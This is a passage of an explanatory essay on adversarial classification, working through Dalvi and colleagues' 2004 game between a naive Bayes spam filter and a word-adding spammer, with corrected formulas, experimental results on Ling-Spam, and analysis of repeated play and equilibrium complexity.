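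These methods depend on the classifier's score being a sum. With naive Bayes, the adversary can easily find a version that passes, if one exists, by giving every feature it can change its most innocent value. For classifiers that combine many decision trees, even finding one passing version is NP-complete, as *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) presents a more general method, which treats a disguise as a path of small changes and looks for the lowest-cost path with A*, a standard graph-search algorithm. In one test, a relaxed version of the search was about 1,000 times faster and still guaranteed a cost of at most five times the minimum.

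### Two ways to shorten the search

Some messages are so far above the threshold that no affordable disguise exists, and Dalvi and colleagues give a quick test that identifies many of them. It divides the drop from each possible change by its cost and takes the highest ratio. The adversary should send the message unchanged if

max [ΔLO(i, x_i′) / W_i(x_i, x_i′)] < gap(x) / [U_A(−,+) − U_A(+,+)]

This is safe because no combination of changes can have a better ratio than the best single change. If spending the whole budget at that ratio would not close the gap, no combination within the budget will. In the three-word filter, the best ratio is 2.20 for "meeting", so a budget of 1.5 cannot close a gap larger than 3.30. The test misses some hopeless cases. A message with a gap of 3 would go on to the full search, even though the budget covers only one word and no word lowers the log-odds by more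 than 2.20.

The other pruning rule helps when costs take only a few different values. It groups the possible changes by cost. If a group contains several new values for the same feature, the rule keeps only the one with the largest drop, because any disguise that used one of the others could switch to it at no extra cost and still pass.

The rule then ranks the changes in each group from the largest drop to the smallest and keeps them only until their combined drop reaches the gap. (Dalvi and colleagues print the two inequalities for this cutoff the wrong way round.) The adversary never needs a discarded change. If a disguise includes one along with every kept change in its group, the kept changes are enough by themselves and the discarded one only adds cost. If the disguise leaves out a kept change, the adversary can use it in place of the discarded one at the same cost and get at least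 as large a drop.

The swap always works if each feature can change in only one way, as when the adversary can only add words. If a feature can change to several values, the change left out of the disguise may belong to a feature that the disguise already changes at a different cost. The feature can't take both values, so the swap can fail and the cutoff may remove part of the cheapest disguise.

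### When a greedy search is enough

If the adversary can only add words and every word costs the same, the cheapest disguise adds the fewest words. A greedy search finds it by repeatedly adding the missing word that lowers the message's score the most, until the message passes. If this takes k words, the k − 1 words that lower the score the most were not enough, so no other set of k − 1 words would have been enough either.

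Adding a word also removes the contribution its absence made to the total, so the drop has to include both effects. A rare word that occurs in 0.1% of spam and 0.6% of innocent mail has log-odds of −1.79 when present, so it looks like a better disguise than "meeting", at −1.61. But its absence is hardly evidence, so adding it lowers the total by only 1.80, compared with 2.20 for "meeting". Dalvi and colleagues write that the adversary adds words in decreasing order of log-odds. Taken literally, this would put the most spam-like words first.

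Greedy search also works when deleting a word costs the adversary the same as adding one. Lowd and Meek used it in this setting to compute the true minimum cost, which they compared with the cost of the disguises their query-based attack found.

When words have different costs, greedy search can miss the cheapest disguise. Suppose adding "thanks" cost only 0.4 while "meeting" still cost 1. "Thanks" would then have the better ratio, 2.45 against 2.20, so an adversary who added the word with the best ratio first would start with it. That would leave a gap of 0.27, and the adversary would have to add "meeting" as well, for a total cost of 1.4. Adding "meeting" alone would have been enough, at a cost of 1.

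In the spam experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, the greedy search took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average. When the cost of a word depended on its length, greedy search was no longer enough, and the adversary's calculation took around 500 milliseconds, or longer for emails with log-odds above 50. Even half a second matters little if the spammer sends many copies of the same message.

### The three-word filter under attack

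Both kinds of message that the three-word filter flags can escape with one added word:

| Original words | Share of spam | Original gap | Added word | New gap | Cost | Adversary's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.576 | 1.25 | meeting | −0.95 | 1 | 0.5 |
| free, thanks | 0.144 | 0.27 | meeting | −1.93 | 1 | 0.5 |

The other 28% of spam already passes, so the filter now delivers every spam message and loses 1 on each. Innocent mail has not changed, so the average utility per innocent message is still 0.45. Across all mail, the average is

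0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.45 = −0.275

Without the adversary, the filter's utility was 0.445. A filter that flagged nothing would now do better, with a utility of 0, because this filter catches no spam but still blocks some legitimate mail.

The adversary's average utility per spam message rises from 0.28 × 1.5 = 0.42 to 0.42 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.78. If adding a word cost 1.5 or more, no disguise would be profitable and the filter would keep its utility of 0.445, even though its rule and the adversary's knowledge of it would be the same.

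The classifier's operators know W and U_A too, so they can repeat the calculation and work out which spam messages will arrive with "meeting" added.

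## How the classifier corrects its rule for the disguise

Dalvi and colleagues point out that the adversary changes only one of the probabilities in the classifier's rule. Innocent items arrive unaltered, so P(x′|−) stays the same. The adversary changes what malicious items look like but not how many there are, so P(+) and P(−) also stay the same. The classifier has to recalculate only P(x′|+), the probability that a malicious item looks like x′ when it arrives.

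### The post-attack distribution

Call the new probability P_A(x′|+). To find it, the classifier considers every malicious item x that the adversary might start with, and multiplies the probability of x by the probability that the adversary turns x into x′:

P_A(x′|+) = Σ_x P(x|+) · P_A(x′|x, +)

The classifier can work out the adversary's best response A, so it knows what happens to each x. The second factor is therefore 1 if A(x) = x′ and 0 otherwise. That leaves two ways for a malicious item to arrive as x′. It may have started as something else and received x′ as its disguise, or it may have been x′ from the start and the adversary left it alone:

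P_A(x′|+) = Σ_{x ≠ x′, A(x) = x′} P(x|+) + I(x′) · P(x′|+)

Here I(x′) is 1 if the adversary would leave x′ alone, because it already passes or has no affordable disguise, and 0 if not.

*Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general version for a classifier that is unsure what the adversary will do. It keeps the first formula but lets the second factor take any value between 0 and 1. If both players know each other's costs and probabilities, this factor is always 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to the one from 2004.

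If naive Bayes passes x′, the correction can raise the probability that a malicious item looks like x′ but never lower it, because disguised items may join those that already did. If naive Bayes flags x′, the adversary would not use it as a disguise, so the sum is empty. In that case, the probability stays the same if the adversary has no worthwhile disguise for x′, and otherwise drops to zero.

### The corrected rule

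The classifier compares conditional utilities as before, with P_A(x′|+) in place of P(x′|+). For each item x′ that arrives, it does the following:

1. Compute P⁻ = P(−) · P(x′|−), using the naive Bayes product for the second factor.
2. Compute P⁺ = P(+) · P_A(x′|+).
3. Compute the utility of flagging the item, U(+|x′) = P⁺ · U_C(+,+) + P⁻ · U_C(+,−).
4. Compute the utility of passing it, U(−|x′) = P⁺ · U_C(−,+) + P⁻ · U_C(−,−).
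5. Flag the item if U(+|x′) is greater than U(−|x′).

P⁺ and P⁻ do not add up to 1, but dividing both by their sum would not change which utility is greater. The procedure is equivalent to flagging x′ when P⁺/P⁻ exceeds the same odds threshold as before, 5.5 in the three-word filter.

The published algorithm has a misprint in step 3, where it gives U_C(−,+) instead of U_C(+,−). The second term concerns an innocent item that the classifier flags, so it should use the utility of a false positive. With the misprint, that utility would not appear in the rule, and the three-word filter would use a threshold of 1 whether the utility was −10 or −1,000.

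The best set of features to measure may also change once the classifier accounts for an attack. Dalvi and colleagues note that the classifier can search for the new set with the same methods as before.

### The three-word filter corrected

The adversary adds "meeting" to every spam message that contains "free" and lacks "meeting". Messages with only "free" make up 0.576 of spam and now arrive with "free" and "meeting", joining the 0.064 that already had just those two words. Messages with "free" and "thanks" make up 0.144 of spam and now arrive with all three words, joining the 0.016 that already had them.

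| Words present | Share of spam before | Share of spam after | Share of innocent mail | Odds after | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.576 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 | pass |
| free, thanks | 0.144 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | pass |
| free, meeting | 0.064 | 0.640 | 0.030 | 21.3 | flag |
| all three | 0.016 | 0.160 | 0.020 | 8.0 | flag |
| any without "free" | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.900 | at most 0.53 | pass |

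The filter has reversed its decision on all four kinds of message that contain "free". It used to flag messages with "free" alone, which were the most typical kind of spam. It now passes these messages as innocent, on the assumption that no spammer will send one.

The corrected filter flags 80% of spam and 5% of innocent mail. Its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per spam message and 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 per innocent message, or 0.525 across all mail, compared with −0.275 for the uncorrected filter under the same attack. The adversary now gets only 20% of its spam delivered, and adding words still lowers its utility by an average of 0.72 per spam message. Its average utility per spam message therefore falls from 0.78 to 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.72 = −0.42.

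### Why the filter does better than with no adversary

The corrected filter's 0.525 is also higher than the 0.445 the original filter earned before the attack. At that point, 8% of spam contained both "free" and "meeting" by chance, and the filter let it through because too many legitimate messages looked the same. The adversary then altered another 72% of spam to match the same two kinds of message. That made them worth flagging, so the filter now catches the original 8% as well.

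The number of false positives does not change. The filter used to flag innocent messages that had "free" without "meeting", and it now flags those that have both words. Each group makes up 5% of innocent mail, because "meeting" occurs in exactly half of it. The whole gain therefore comes from catching an extra 8% of spam. Half the mail is spam, and catching a spam message is worth 2 more than missing it, so the gain is 0.5 × 0.08 × 2 = 0.08.

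An attack can help the classifier in this way only because the adversary alters spam and not innocent mail, which makes the alteration evidence that a message is spam. If someone also added "meeting" to innocent messages with "free", no rule could do better than the best rule for unaltered mail, since a filter could always make the same change itself before classifying a message.

But the classifier does not always gain from the attack. Suppose "meeting" occurred in 90% of innocent mail instead of 50%. With no adversary, the original filter would have a utility of 0.665, because hardly any innocent message would have "free" without "meeting". After the attack, the disguised spam would have the same words as much more of the innocent mail. The corrected filter would flag messages with "free" and "meeting", where the odds of spam would be 11.9, but would have to pass messages with all three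 words, where the odds would be 4.4. Its utility would be 0.343, well below 0.665 but still better than the −0.055 of an uncorrected filter.

Naveiro and colleagues tested their corrected classifier on 4,601 real messages described by 54 words, with a simulated adversary who could add at most one word to each spam. It had higher accuracy and utility on the attacked messages than naive Bayes had on the unaltered ones, mostly because it produced fewer false positives. The adversary rarely left a spam unaltered, so a message's resemblance to ordinary spam was evidence that it was legitimate. The adversary's costs and gains matched the averages assumed in the classifier, which probably made the correction look better than it would against real spammers.

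### Too many possible originals

We can check every possible original by hand when the vocabulary has three words, but with a real vocabulary the sum in the formula is far too long to compute. If the adversary can add any word, a message with 100 distinct words could have started as any subset of them, which gives 2^100, or about 10^30, possibilities. Even if the adversary can add at most 20 words, there are more than 10^20. For each candidate, the classifier would have to find the lowest-cost disguise and check whether it was x′.

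Dalvi and colleagues avoid most of this work with two results about cheapest disguises. The first is a lemma stating that every change in a cheapest disguise is necessary. Let x′ be the cheapest disguise of a flagged item x. For every feature i that differs between them,

gap(x′) + LO(x_i) − LO(x_i′) > 0

The left side is the gap that x′ would have if the adversary undid the change to feature i. If this gap were zero or less, the item would still pass without that change, so the adversary would have a cheaper disguise than x′.

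This rules out many words. If a message arrives with a gap of −0.5, a word that lowered the log-odds by only 0.3 cannot be part of a disguise, because the message would have passed without it. In the three-word filter, no message without "free" can be a disguise, since removing any one of its words still leaves the gap below zero. The classifier can therefore keep the old odds for all four kinds of message without "free".

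### Partial disguises lead to the same place

The lemma leaves a list of single changes the adversary might have made, but the number of combinations can still be exponential. The second result, a theorem, covers items that are already partway to a disguise. Suppose the lowest-cost disguise of one spam adds "meeting", "agenda" and "minutes". If another spam is identical except that it already contains "agenda", its lowest-cost disguise adds the other two words and produces the same message.

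To prove this in general, let x be a flagged item and x′ its cheapest disguise. Let z be an item with some but not all of the changes from x to x′. Costs add up across features, so

W(x, x′) = W(x, z) + W(z, x′)

The classifier must flag z. Otherwise z would be a disguise for x, and it would cost less than x′ because it needs fewer changes.

Now suppose that z had a cheaper disguise than x′. Call it y, so that W(z, y) < W(z, x′). The triangle inequality states that going from x to y directly costs no more than going through z. Therefore

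W(x, y) ≤ W(x, z) + W(z, y) < W(x, z) + W(z, x′) = W(x, x′)

This would make y a cheaper disguise for x than x′, which contradicts the choice of x′. So no disguise for z is cheaper than x′. If the adversary could afford to turn x into x′, it can also afford the remaining changes from z to x′.

The first equation can fail if costs do not add up in this way, as in Li and Vorobeychik's cost function for synonyms.

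The published proof also assumes that any other disguise costs more than the one the adversary chooses, so it doesn't cover ties, which are common when every word has the same cost. If the three-word filter's penalty for a false positive were 20, it would originally flag only messages that contain "free" without "meeting" or "thanks", and adding either word would get such a message through. If the rule were corrected for "meeting" but the adversary added "thanks", the classifier would flag the wrong messages and miss every disguised one. The classifier therefore has to break ties the same way the adversary does.

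The theorem lets the classifier quickly narrow the search. If x′ is the disguise of an item that differs from it by several feature changes, it is also the disguise of each item that differs from it by only one of those changes. The classifier can therefore test each single change that passed the lemma by undoing it, running the adversary's algorithm on the result, and checking whether the algorithm returns x′. A change that fails this test cannot be part of a larger disguise that produces x′, so the only possible originals left are those that differ from x′ by some combination of the changes that passed.

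### Bounds on the sum

If many single changes pass the test, checking all their combinations may still take too long. Dalvi and colleagues then use a lower and an upper bound on the sum. For each feature i with at least one such change, let r_i be the ratio

r_i = P(x′ with feature i restored | +) / P(x′|+)

If the feature has several possible original values, r_i is the sum of their ratios. The bounds are

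P(x′|+) · Σ r_i ≤ Σ_{x ≠ x′, A(x) = x′} P(x|+) ≤ P(x′|+) · [Π (1 + r_i) − 1]

The lower bound counts only the originals that differ from x′ in one feature. The classifier has already confirmed that the adversary would turn each of these into x′. The upper bound also counts every combination of those differences, whether or not the adversary would turn the resulting original into x′. Under naive Bayes, changing several features multiplies the probability by the ratio for each, so expanding the product gives one term for every combination. The −1 removes the term for no changes.

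The factor P(x′|+) in front of the upper bound is missing from at least one text version of the paper. The factor is necessary because the product adds up ratios, while the sum in the middle adds up probabilities.

A variant of the three-word filter illustrates both bounds. Suppose the cost of a false positive were only 3, so that the threshold was 2. The filter would then flag messages that contain "free" alone or with just one of "thanks" and "meeting". It would pass messages with "free" only if they contained all three words, and these make up 1.6% of spam.

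Removing "meeting" from such a message gives one of the flagged kinds, with probability 0.144 and a ratio of 9. Removing "thanks" gives another, with probability 0.064 and a ratio of 4. The adversary can turn either kind into the three-word message by adding one word. The lower bound is 0.016 × (9 + 4) = 0.208, and the upper bound is 0.016 × (10 × 5 − 1) = 0.784. Without the factor of 0.016, the upper bound would be 49, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

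The bounds differ by 0.576, the share of spam with only "free". Such a message would need two added words to pass. With the usual budget of 1.5, the adversary can't add both words, so the true sum equals the lower bound. A budget of 2.5 is enough for both, and the sum then equals the upper bound.

The classifier may not need to know which is correct. Adding the 0.016 of spam that had all three words from the start to the lower bound gives 0.224. Only 0.020 of innocent mail has all three words, so the odds are at least 11.2 and the filter should flag the message. In general, the classifier can flag an item if the lower bound puts its odds above the threshold, and pass it if even the upper bound does not. If neither bound decides the case and few changes passed the test, the classifier can check every combination of those changes.

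The upper bound becomes very loose as the number of possible changes grows. With ten words that each have a ratio of 9, the lower bound is 90 times P(x′|+) and the upper bound is about 10 billion times. Dalvi and colleagues report that predictions based on the lower bound alone worked well, and that the classifier's calculation took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average. Using the lower bound can only understate the odds that an item is malicious, so any mistakes it causes are missed spam, which carries a much smaller penalty than false positives in their experiments.

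### Sampling the originals

Later methods estimate the sum from a random sample of possible originals, so the amount of computation depends on the sample size instead of the number of possible originals. Naveiro and colleagues draw malicious items that could have led to x′ and average the probabilities that the adversary would turn each one into x′. They restrict the draws to these items because a random spam message would rarely be a possible original of x′. The program can stop early if the estimate is more than two standard deviations above the level needed for flagging.

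This still requires a classifier that models how often each kind of item occurs, as naive Bayes does, but many classifiers estimate only the probability of each class given the features. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*, extend the approach to these classifiers through simulation. Their program draws an item from a model of unaltered data, draws its class, and simulates what the adversary would do to it. It keeps the original item only if the altered version matches the observed x′. With many features, exact matches are rare, so the program accepts altered versions that are close enough on a few summary measures.

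Suppose we simulate 1,000 spam and 1,000 innocent messages for the three-word filter and observe a message with "free" and "meeting". On average, 670 simulated messages will match it: 576 disguised spams, 64 unaltered spams and 30 innocent messages. That is 640 spams to 30 innocent messages, the same odds of 21.3 as before.

Gallego and colleagues average the original classifier's probabilities over the matching originals instead of counting the classes directly, which here gives odds of only about 10. The average leaves out some evidence, because the original classifier gives a message with "free" alone some chance of being innocent, but the adversary would never have added "meeting" to an innocent message. In this example the odds are still above the threshold, but keeping the class from each simulated draw would avoid the error.

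### The five assumptions

Dalvi and colleagues state five assumptions, two for the adversary's strategy and three more for the classifier's.

1. Both players know all the costs, utilities and naive Bayes probabilities. The adversary needs them to find its cheapest disguise, and the classifier needs them to repeat that calculation when it looks for possible originals. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that real adversaries try to conceal such information.
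2. The adversary believes that the classifier is unaware of it and still uses naive Bayes. This makes A a fixed function that the classifier can compute before choosing its new rule. If the adversary anticipated the correction, A would depend on the new rule and the new rule would depend on A.
3. The classifier assumes that the adversary plays its best response. This is what turns the weights in the first formula into 0 or 1. If 30% of spammers sent their messages unaltered, the odds for "free" alone would be 0.3 × 19.2 = 5.8, and the three-word filter should go on flagging it.
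4. Nobody has tampered with the training data. The classifier uses them to estimate P(x|+) for the originals, so they must show what spam looked like before the attack. In mail collected after the attack, "meeting" would appear in 82% of spam instead of 10%.
5. Every change costs something, and changing a feature in two steps never costs less than changing it directly. The lemma uses the first part and the theorem uses both. The costs need not be the same in both directions, so the results also apply to the three-word filter, where adding a word costs 1 and deleting one is impossible.

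The second assumption can hold only until the adversary notices that its disguises have stopped working. A spammer who learned of the new rule could stop adding "meeting" and send "free" alone.

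## What the spam experiments showed, and what happens when play continues

Dalvi and colleagues tested the corrected rule on two collections of real email, with simulated spammers who never notice that the rule has changed. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages, all about conferences or jobs, and 789 spams.

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues had built Ling-Spam for *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. Publishing a real inbox would have exposed its owner's private mail, so they combined spam Androutsopoulos had received with messages from a moderated mailing list for linguists. They note that the list's messages cover a narrower range of topics than most people's mail.

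The tests used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides a collection into ten parts, trains on nine of them, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. The spammer gained 20 from each delivered spam and nothing from a blocked one. It could disguise its messages in one of three ways:

- It could add words at a cost of 1 each, up to 20 words.
- It could add words at a cost of 0.1 per character, up to 200 characters.
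- It could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each.

The classifier's utilities were those of the three-word filter, with a penalty of 10, 100 or 1,000 for a false positive.

### Results on Ling-Spam

For a penalty of 10, the table compares ordinary naive Bayes with the adversary-aware classifier, which uses the corrected rule. The average utilities are calculated from the published counts.

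| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Utility | Spam missed by adversary-aware classifier | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 0.927 | – | – |
| Added words | 481 | 0.660 | 93 | 0.936 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 0.663 | 94 | 0.935 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 0.710 | 164 | 0.883 |

Naive Bayes also flagged two legitimate messages in every row. The adversary-aware classifier flagged one in the synonym test and none in the others.

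When the spammer could add 20 words of its choice, naive Bayes missed every spam, and its utility fell slightly below the 0.667 of a mailbox with no filter. The linguists' specialised vocabulary probably helped the spammer, since a word that is common on their list and almost absent from spam greatly lowers a message's log-odds of being spam.

The adversary-aware classifier did about as well against a spammer who added words as naive Bayes did with no adversary. Naive Bayes had originally let 94 spams through, so the spammer had no reason to alter them. Judging by the counts, the new classifier appears to have caught all 387 disguised messages and one of those 94.

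The classifier had more trouble with synonyms. The synonym test treated each word position as a feature instead of recording which words were present, and the paper gives no separate result for unaltered mail under that model. Some of the 164 misses may therefore be unrelated to the attack.

On Email-Data, where more than half the messages are spam, the attacks pushed the utility of naive Bayes below zero. The adversary-aware classifier still caught a large share of the spam in every test, though the paper gives exact counts only for Ling-Spam.

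The slowest calculation was the adversary's when a word's cost depended on its length. Even that took only about half a second per email, so speed was not an obstacle.

### How much depends on one false positive

With higher penalties, the adversary-aware classifier again missed one fewer spam under the word-adding attack than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. It missed 123 against 124 at a penalty of 100, and 164 against 165 at 1,000. It had no false positives in either case, while naive Bayes had one.

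At a penalty of 1,000, naive Bayes had an average utility of only 0.540 on unaltered mail, which is worse than having no filter. Under attack its utility fell to 0.321, while the adversary-aware classifier reached 0.887. One legitimate message accounts for about 0.346 of this 0.565 difference, more than the 317 spams that account for the rest.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues had run into the same problem when they counted a false positive as 999 missed spams. Their filter beat having no filter only when it used exactly 300 words as features and flagged no legitimate mail. They concluded that naive Bayes was not safe enough if the mail system deletes blocked messages. If the system instead returns them and asks senders to resend them to a private address, they thought it was reasonable to count a false positive as 9 missed spams.

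The drop from two false positives to none at a penalty of 10 is too small to prove much. The later test by Naveiro and colleagues is better evidence that an attack can reduce false positives.

### What the experiments left out

The largest omission is measurement costs, which are negligible for email. The experiments also covered only naive Bayes, and neither collection's legitimate mail resembles an ordinary inbox.

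The paper includes one test of ordinary drift. Dalvi and colleagues trained both classifiers on Ling-Spam and applied them to Email-Data, ignoring the proportion of spam because it differs so much between the two. The results were only marginally worse than after training on Email-Data itself. However, the linguists' list also carried job postings, so the legitimate mail in the two collections may have had much in common.

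A more basic limitation is that the simulated spammer has exactly the costs, budget and method of choosing a disguise that the classifier assumes. The experiments therefore show that the classifier can quickly recognise the results of a known procedure, but not how well it would do against spammers who behave differently.

Even a wrong estimate of the spammer's costs can be enough to make the correction harmful. Suppose the operators of the three-word filter believe that adding a word costs 1 when it really costs 1.6. Delivery is worth only 1.5, so no disguise is profitable and all spam arrives unaltered. The corrected filter looks for "free" together with "meeting", which only 8% of this spam contains. Its average utility is 0.08 − 0.92 = −0.84 per spam message and still 0.45 per innocent message. Across all mail, that is

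0.5 × (−0.84) + 0.5 × 0.45 = −0.195

Naveiro and colleagues tested related errors by varying the adversary's belief about how likely the classifier was to flag each message, while a game-theoretic classifier continued to assume one known value. When the variations were small, this classifier did about as well as a version that treated the value as uncertain. When they were larger, it fell behind that version, whose accuracy stayed above 87%. But if the adversary behaved as expected, a classifier that assumed a lot of uncertainty did worse.

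### When the adversary learns the new rule

A spammer who knows the corrected rule has no reason to change its messages, just like one who cannot change them profitably. Messages with "free" alone, or with "free" and "thanks", now pass unchanged. The rule catches only the 8% of spam that contained both "free" and "meeting" from the start, and the spammer cannot get those messages through because it cannot delete words.

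The following table gives the classifier's average utility per message, with the adversary's average utility per spam in brackets.

| | Spam unaltered | "Meeting" added |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 0.445 (0.42) | −0.275 (0.78) |
| Corrected filter | −0.195 (1.38) | 0.525 (−0.42) |

Against the original filter, the spammer does better by adding "meeting". The classifier's best response is the corrected filter, and the spammer's best response to that is to stop adding the word. Once spam arrives unaltered, the classifier does best to bring back the original filter. The cycle then repeats with a period of two, as each player alternates between two strategies.

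No other pair of deterministic strategies would end the cycle. The filter flags a kind of message only if the odds of spam are above 5.5. Messages with just "free" and messages with just "free" and "meeting" each make up 3% of innocent mail, so the filter would flag either kind only if it contained more than 16.5% of all spam. The spammer adds at most one word to a message, so neither kind can reach 16.5% without the spam that started with "free" alone.

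That spam makes up 57.6% of the total, and a deterministic adversary sends all of it as one of the two kinds of message. This raises the odds for that kind to at least 19.2, whichever kind it is, so the filter's best response is to flag it and pass the other. The spammer can then do better by switching to the kind that passes, so no pair of deterministic strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for a zero-sum game in which the adversary can slightly alter items of both classes. If alterations carry no penalty, the adversary may push every item toward the boundary between the classes, even if no predictions change. The best boundary can then stay where it was, which gives a trivial equilibrium. If alterations are penalized, the adversary changes only the items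 it can get across the boundary. Few items of their class remain in the area they came from, so the classifier's best response is to assign that area to the other class. The same thing happens when the three-word filter starts passing messages with "free" alone. The paper shows that the penalized version of its game has no deterministic equilibrium either.

### The repeated game of 2004

Dalvi and colleagues also let play continue past one move each, using Ling-Spam and the spammer with a cost of 1 per added word. The adversary's method works only against naive Bayes, so they had to simplify the later rounds. In each round, the adversary trains a naive Bayes model on the latest classifier's decisions and adds the words that best fool this model. The classifier then corrects for those changes. The adversary's model performed about as well as the classifier it imitated.

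The adversary-aware classifier did significantly better than plain naive Bayes in every round, with the largest difference at a penalty of 1,000. The game never reached an equilibrium, and the classifier's utility alternated between two values.

This happens because adding an innocent word to spam makes the word look less innocent. Suppose we retrain the three-word naive Bayes filter on correctly labelled mail after the spammer has added "meeting". The word now occurs in 82% of spam and still in 50% of innocent mail, so the log-odds it contributes when present rise from −1.61 to 0.49. A message with only "free" now has spam odds of 3.8 and passes, while one with "free" and "meeting" has odds of 17.5. The retrained filter makes the same decisions as the corrected one for all eight kinds of message.

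The spammer now has no reason to add "meeting". In the next round the word occurs in only 10% of spam, its log-odds return to −1.61, and adding it helps spam pass again. (The paper mistakenly says the word has "high" log-odds when it becomes useful again, but words that help spam pass have low log-odds.) The three-word filter's utility alternates between 0.525 and 0.445 just after each update, and between −0.275 and −0.195 just before each update.

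Similar cycles occur in games that have little to do with spam. *Performative Prediction* gives a one-parameter example in which repeated retraining alternates endlessly between 1 and −1 unless it starts at exactly 0. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), people adjust their features to reach a known threshold. If some people do not adjust, retraining alternates between two thresholds. Those who do adjust gather exactly at the threshold, leaving none of them just below it, so the decision-maker can lower it slightly and do better on everyone else. The lower threshold then changes how people adjust.

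*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) describes an effect even closer to the one with "meeting". Adversarial training repeatedly alters the data to fool a model and retrains the model on the result. In a linear classifier, some features are weak enough for the adversary to reverse which class they point to. If such a feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next is zero or negative, and a negative weight likewise becomes zero or positive. The paper proves that training may therefore never converge.

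Yet the game in that paper does have a deterministic equilibrium, in which the classifier gives these features no weight. Balcan and colleagues attribute the difference from Pinot's result to their adversary, which alters items even when this does not change the prediction. A spammer whose utility falls with every added word would not do this. Their result also shows that play can fail to converge even when an equilibrium exists, so the oscillation on Ling-Spam does not show whether the full spam game has one.

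### The cost of always reacting

How much the classifier loses in such a cycle depends on how fast its operators react. If all four stages of the three-word cycle last equally long, the filter averages a utility of 0.125 per message and the spammer gets 0.54 per spam. If the operators could correct the rule as soon as the spammer changed tactics, the filter would average 0.485.

A spammer who expects such a fast reaction may choose not to disguise its messages. Adding "meeting" earns 0.78 per spam until the filter changes, but −0.42 afterwards, while sending spam unaltered earns a steady 0.42 against the original filter. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, model an adversary who moves first and takes the classifier's response into account. They criticise the 2004 approach for leading to a "never-ending game",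 and for an adversary who bases its strategy on the initial naive Bayes filter instead of the adaptive one.

Training the classifier on old attacks as well as new ones can also avoid the cycle. Li and Vorobeychik propose a retraining method that adds each new disguise to the training data and never removes any. If the number of possible items is finite, the process must eventually run out of new disguises and stop. In their experiments, it usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

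With the three-word filter, this method stops after one round of disguises. The training data then contain the spam both with and without the added "meeting", so the filter flags every message that contains "free". The spammer cannot remove that word, so he cannot evade the filter. The filter's utility is 0.25, which is better than the average over the cycle, but it blocks 10% of innocent mail instead of 5%. This filter isn't an equilibrium strategy, because once the spammer gives up on disguises, the operators would do better to return to the original filter.

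Li and Vorobeychik describe the 2004 method as the first two steps of a longer sequence of best responses. Dritsoula and colleagues object that each player adapts only once, and find that in their own game the classifier has to randomise. Dalvi and colleagues had acknowledged this limit, writing that they focused mainly on a game with one move by each player and touched only briefly on the repeated version. Their list of future work begins with finding the adversary's best strategy against the adversary-aware classifier, then the classifier's best reply to that, and so on. They did not know how far this could be done analytically, or under what conditions repeated play would converge to an equilibrium.

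## Why computing an equilibrium is hard

The operators of a filter could try to compute an equilibrium directly instead of working out one reply after another. Dalvi and colleagues expected this to be intractable in general, mainly because both players have so many strategies.

### Counting the strategies

With n yes-or-no features, there are 2^n possible items. A deterministic classifier gives each item one of two predictions, so there are 2^(2^n) classifiers. In the three-word game, there are 8 kinds of message and 2^8 = 256 filters. With ten words, there are 1,024 kinds of message and 2^1024 filters, a number with 309 digits.

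The adversary has to choose which version of each kind of spam to send. With three words, there are four options for a message that contains none of them (add nothing, or add any one word). There are three options for a message with one word, two for a message with two words, and one for a message with all three. That makes 4 × 3³ × 2³ = 864 strategies, excluding those that ever add two or more words to a message, since doing so costs more than a delivery is worth.

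A payoff table with a row for each filter and a column for each of the adversary's strategies has 256 × 864 = 221,184 cells, which a computer can easily handle. With ten words, the list of rows alone would be too long for any computer to store.

Many of these filters are absurd, such as one that flags only messages with both "meeting" and "thanks". We could keep only the filters that give each word a weight and compare the total with a threshold, as naive Bayes does. This leaves 104 of the 256 filters for three words. For ten words, it leaves fewer than 2^100, a vast reduction but still far too many to list.

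### From one exponential to three

In the worst case, the best general algorithms that Dalvi and colleagues knew for finding Nash equilibria take time exponential in the number of strategies. One simple method shows where the exponential comes from. In a mixed equilibrium, each player uses some strategies with positive probability and never uses the rest. If we knew which strategies each player used, finding the probabilities would be easy. Each player's mixture must make the other's used strategies equally good and the unused ones no better, and these conditions are linear equations and inequalities. Since we don't know which strategies are used, the method tries every combination. The 256 filters alone have 2^256 subsets, or about 10^77.

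With n binary features, there are in general 2^n items, 2^(2^n) classifiers and around 2^(2^(2^n)) combinations to try, so the running time is triply exponential in n.

Dalvi and colleagues also considered correlated equilibria, which are easier to compute. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of strategies from a probability distribution that both players know, and tells each player only its own strategy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying, given what it can infer from its own instruction about the other's. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to have red, and both drivers do best to obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two strategies are drawn independently.

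Let p(C, A) be the probability that the mediator draws classifier C and adversary strategy A. The classifier has no reason to disobey if, for every C and every alternative C′,

Σ_A p(C, A) · [U_C(C, A) − U_C(C′, A)] ≥ 0

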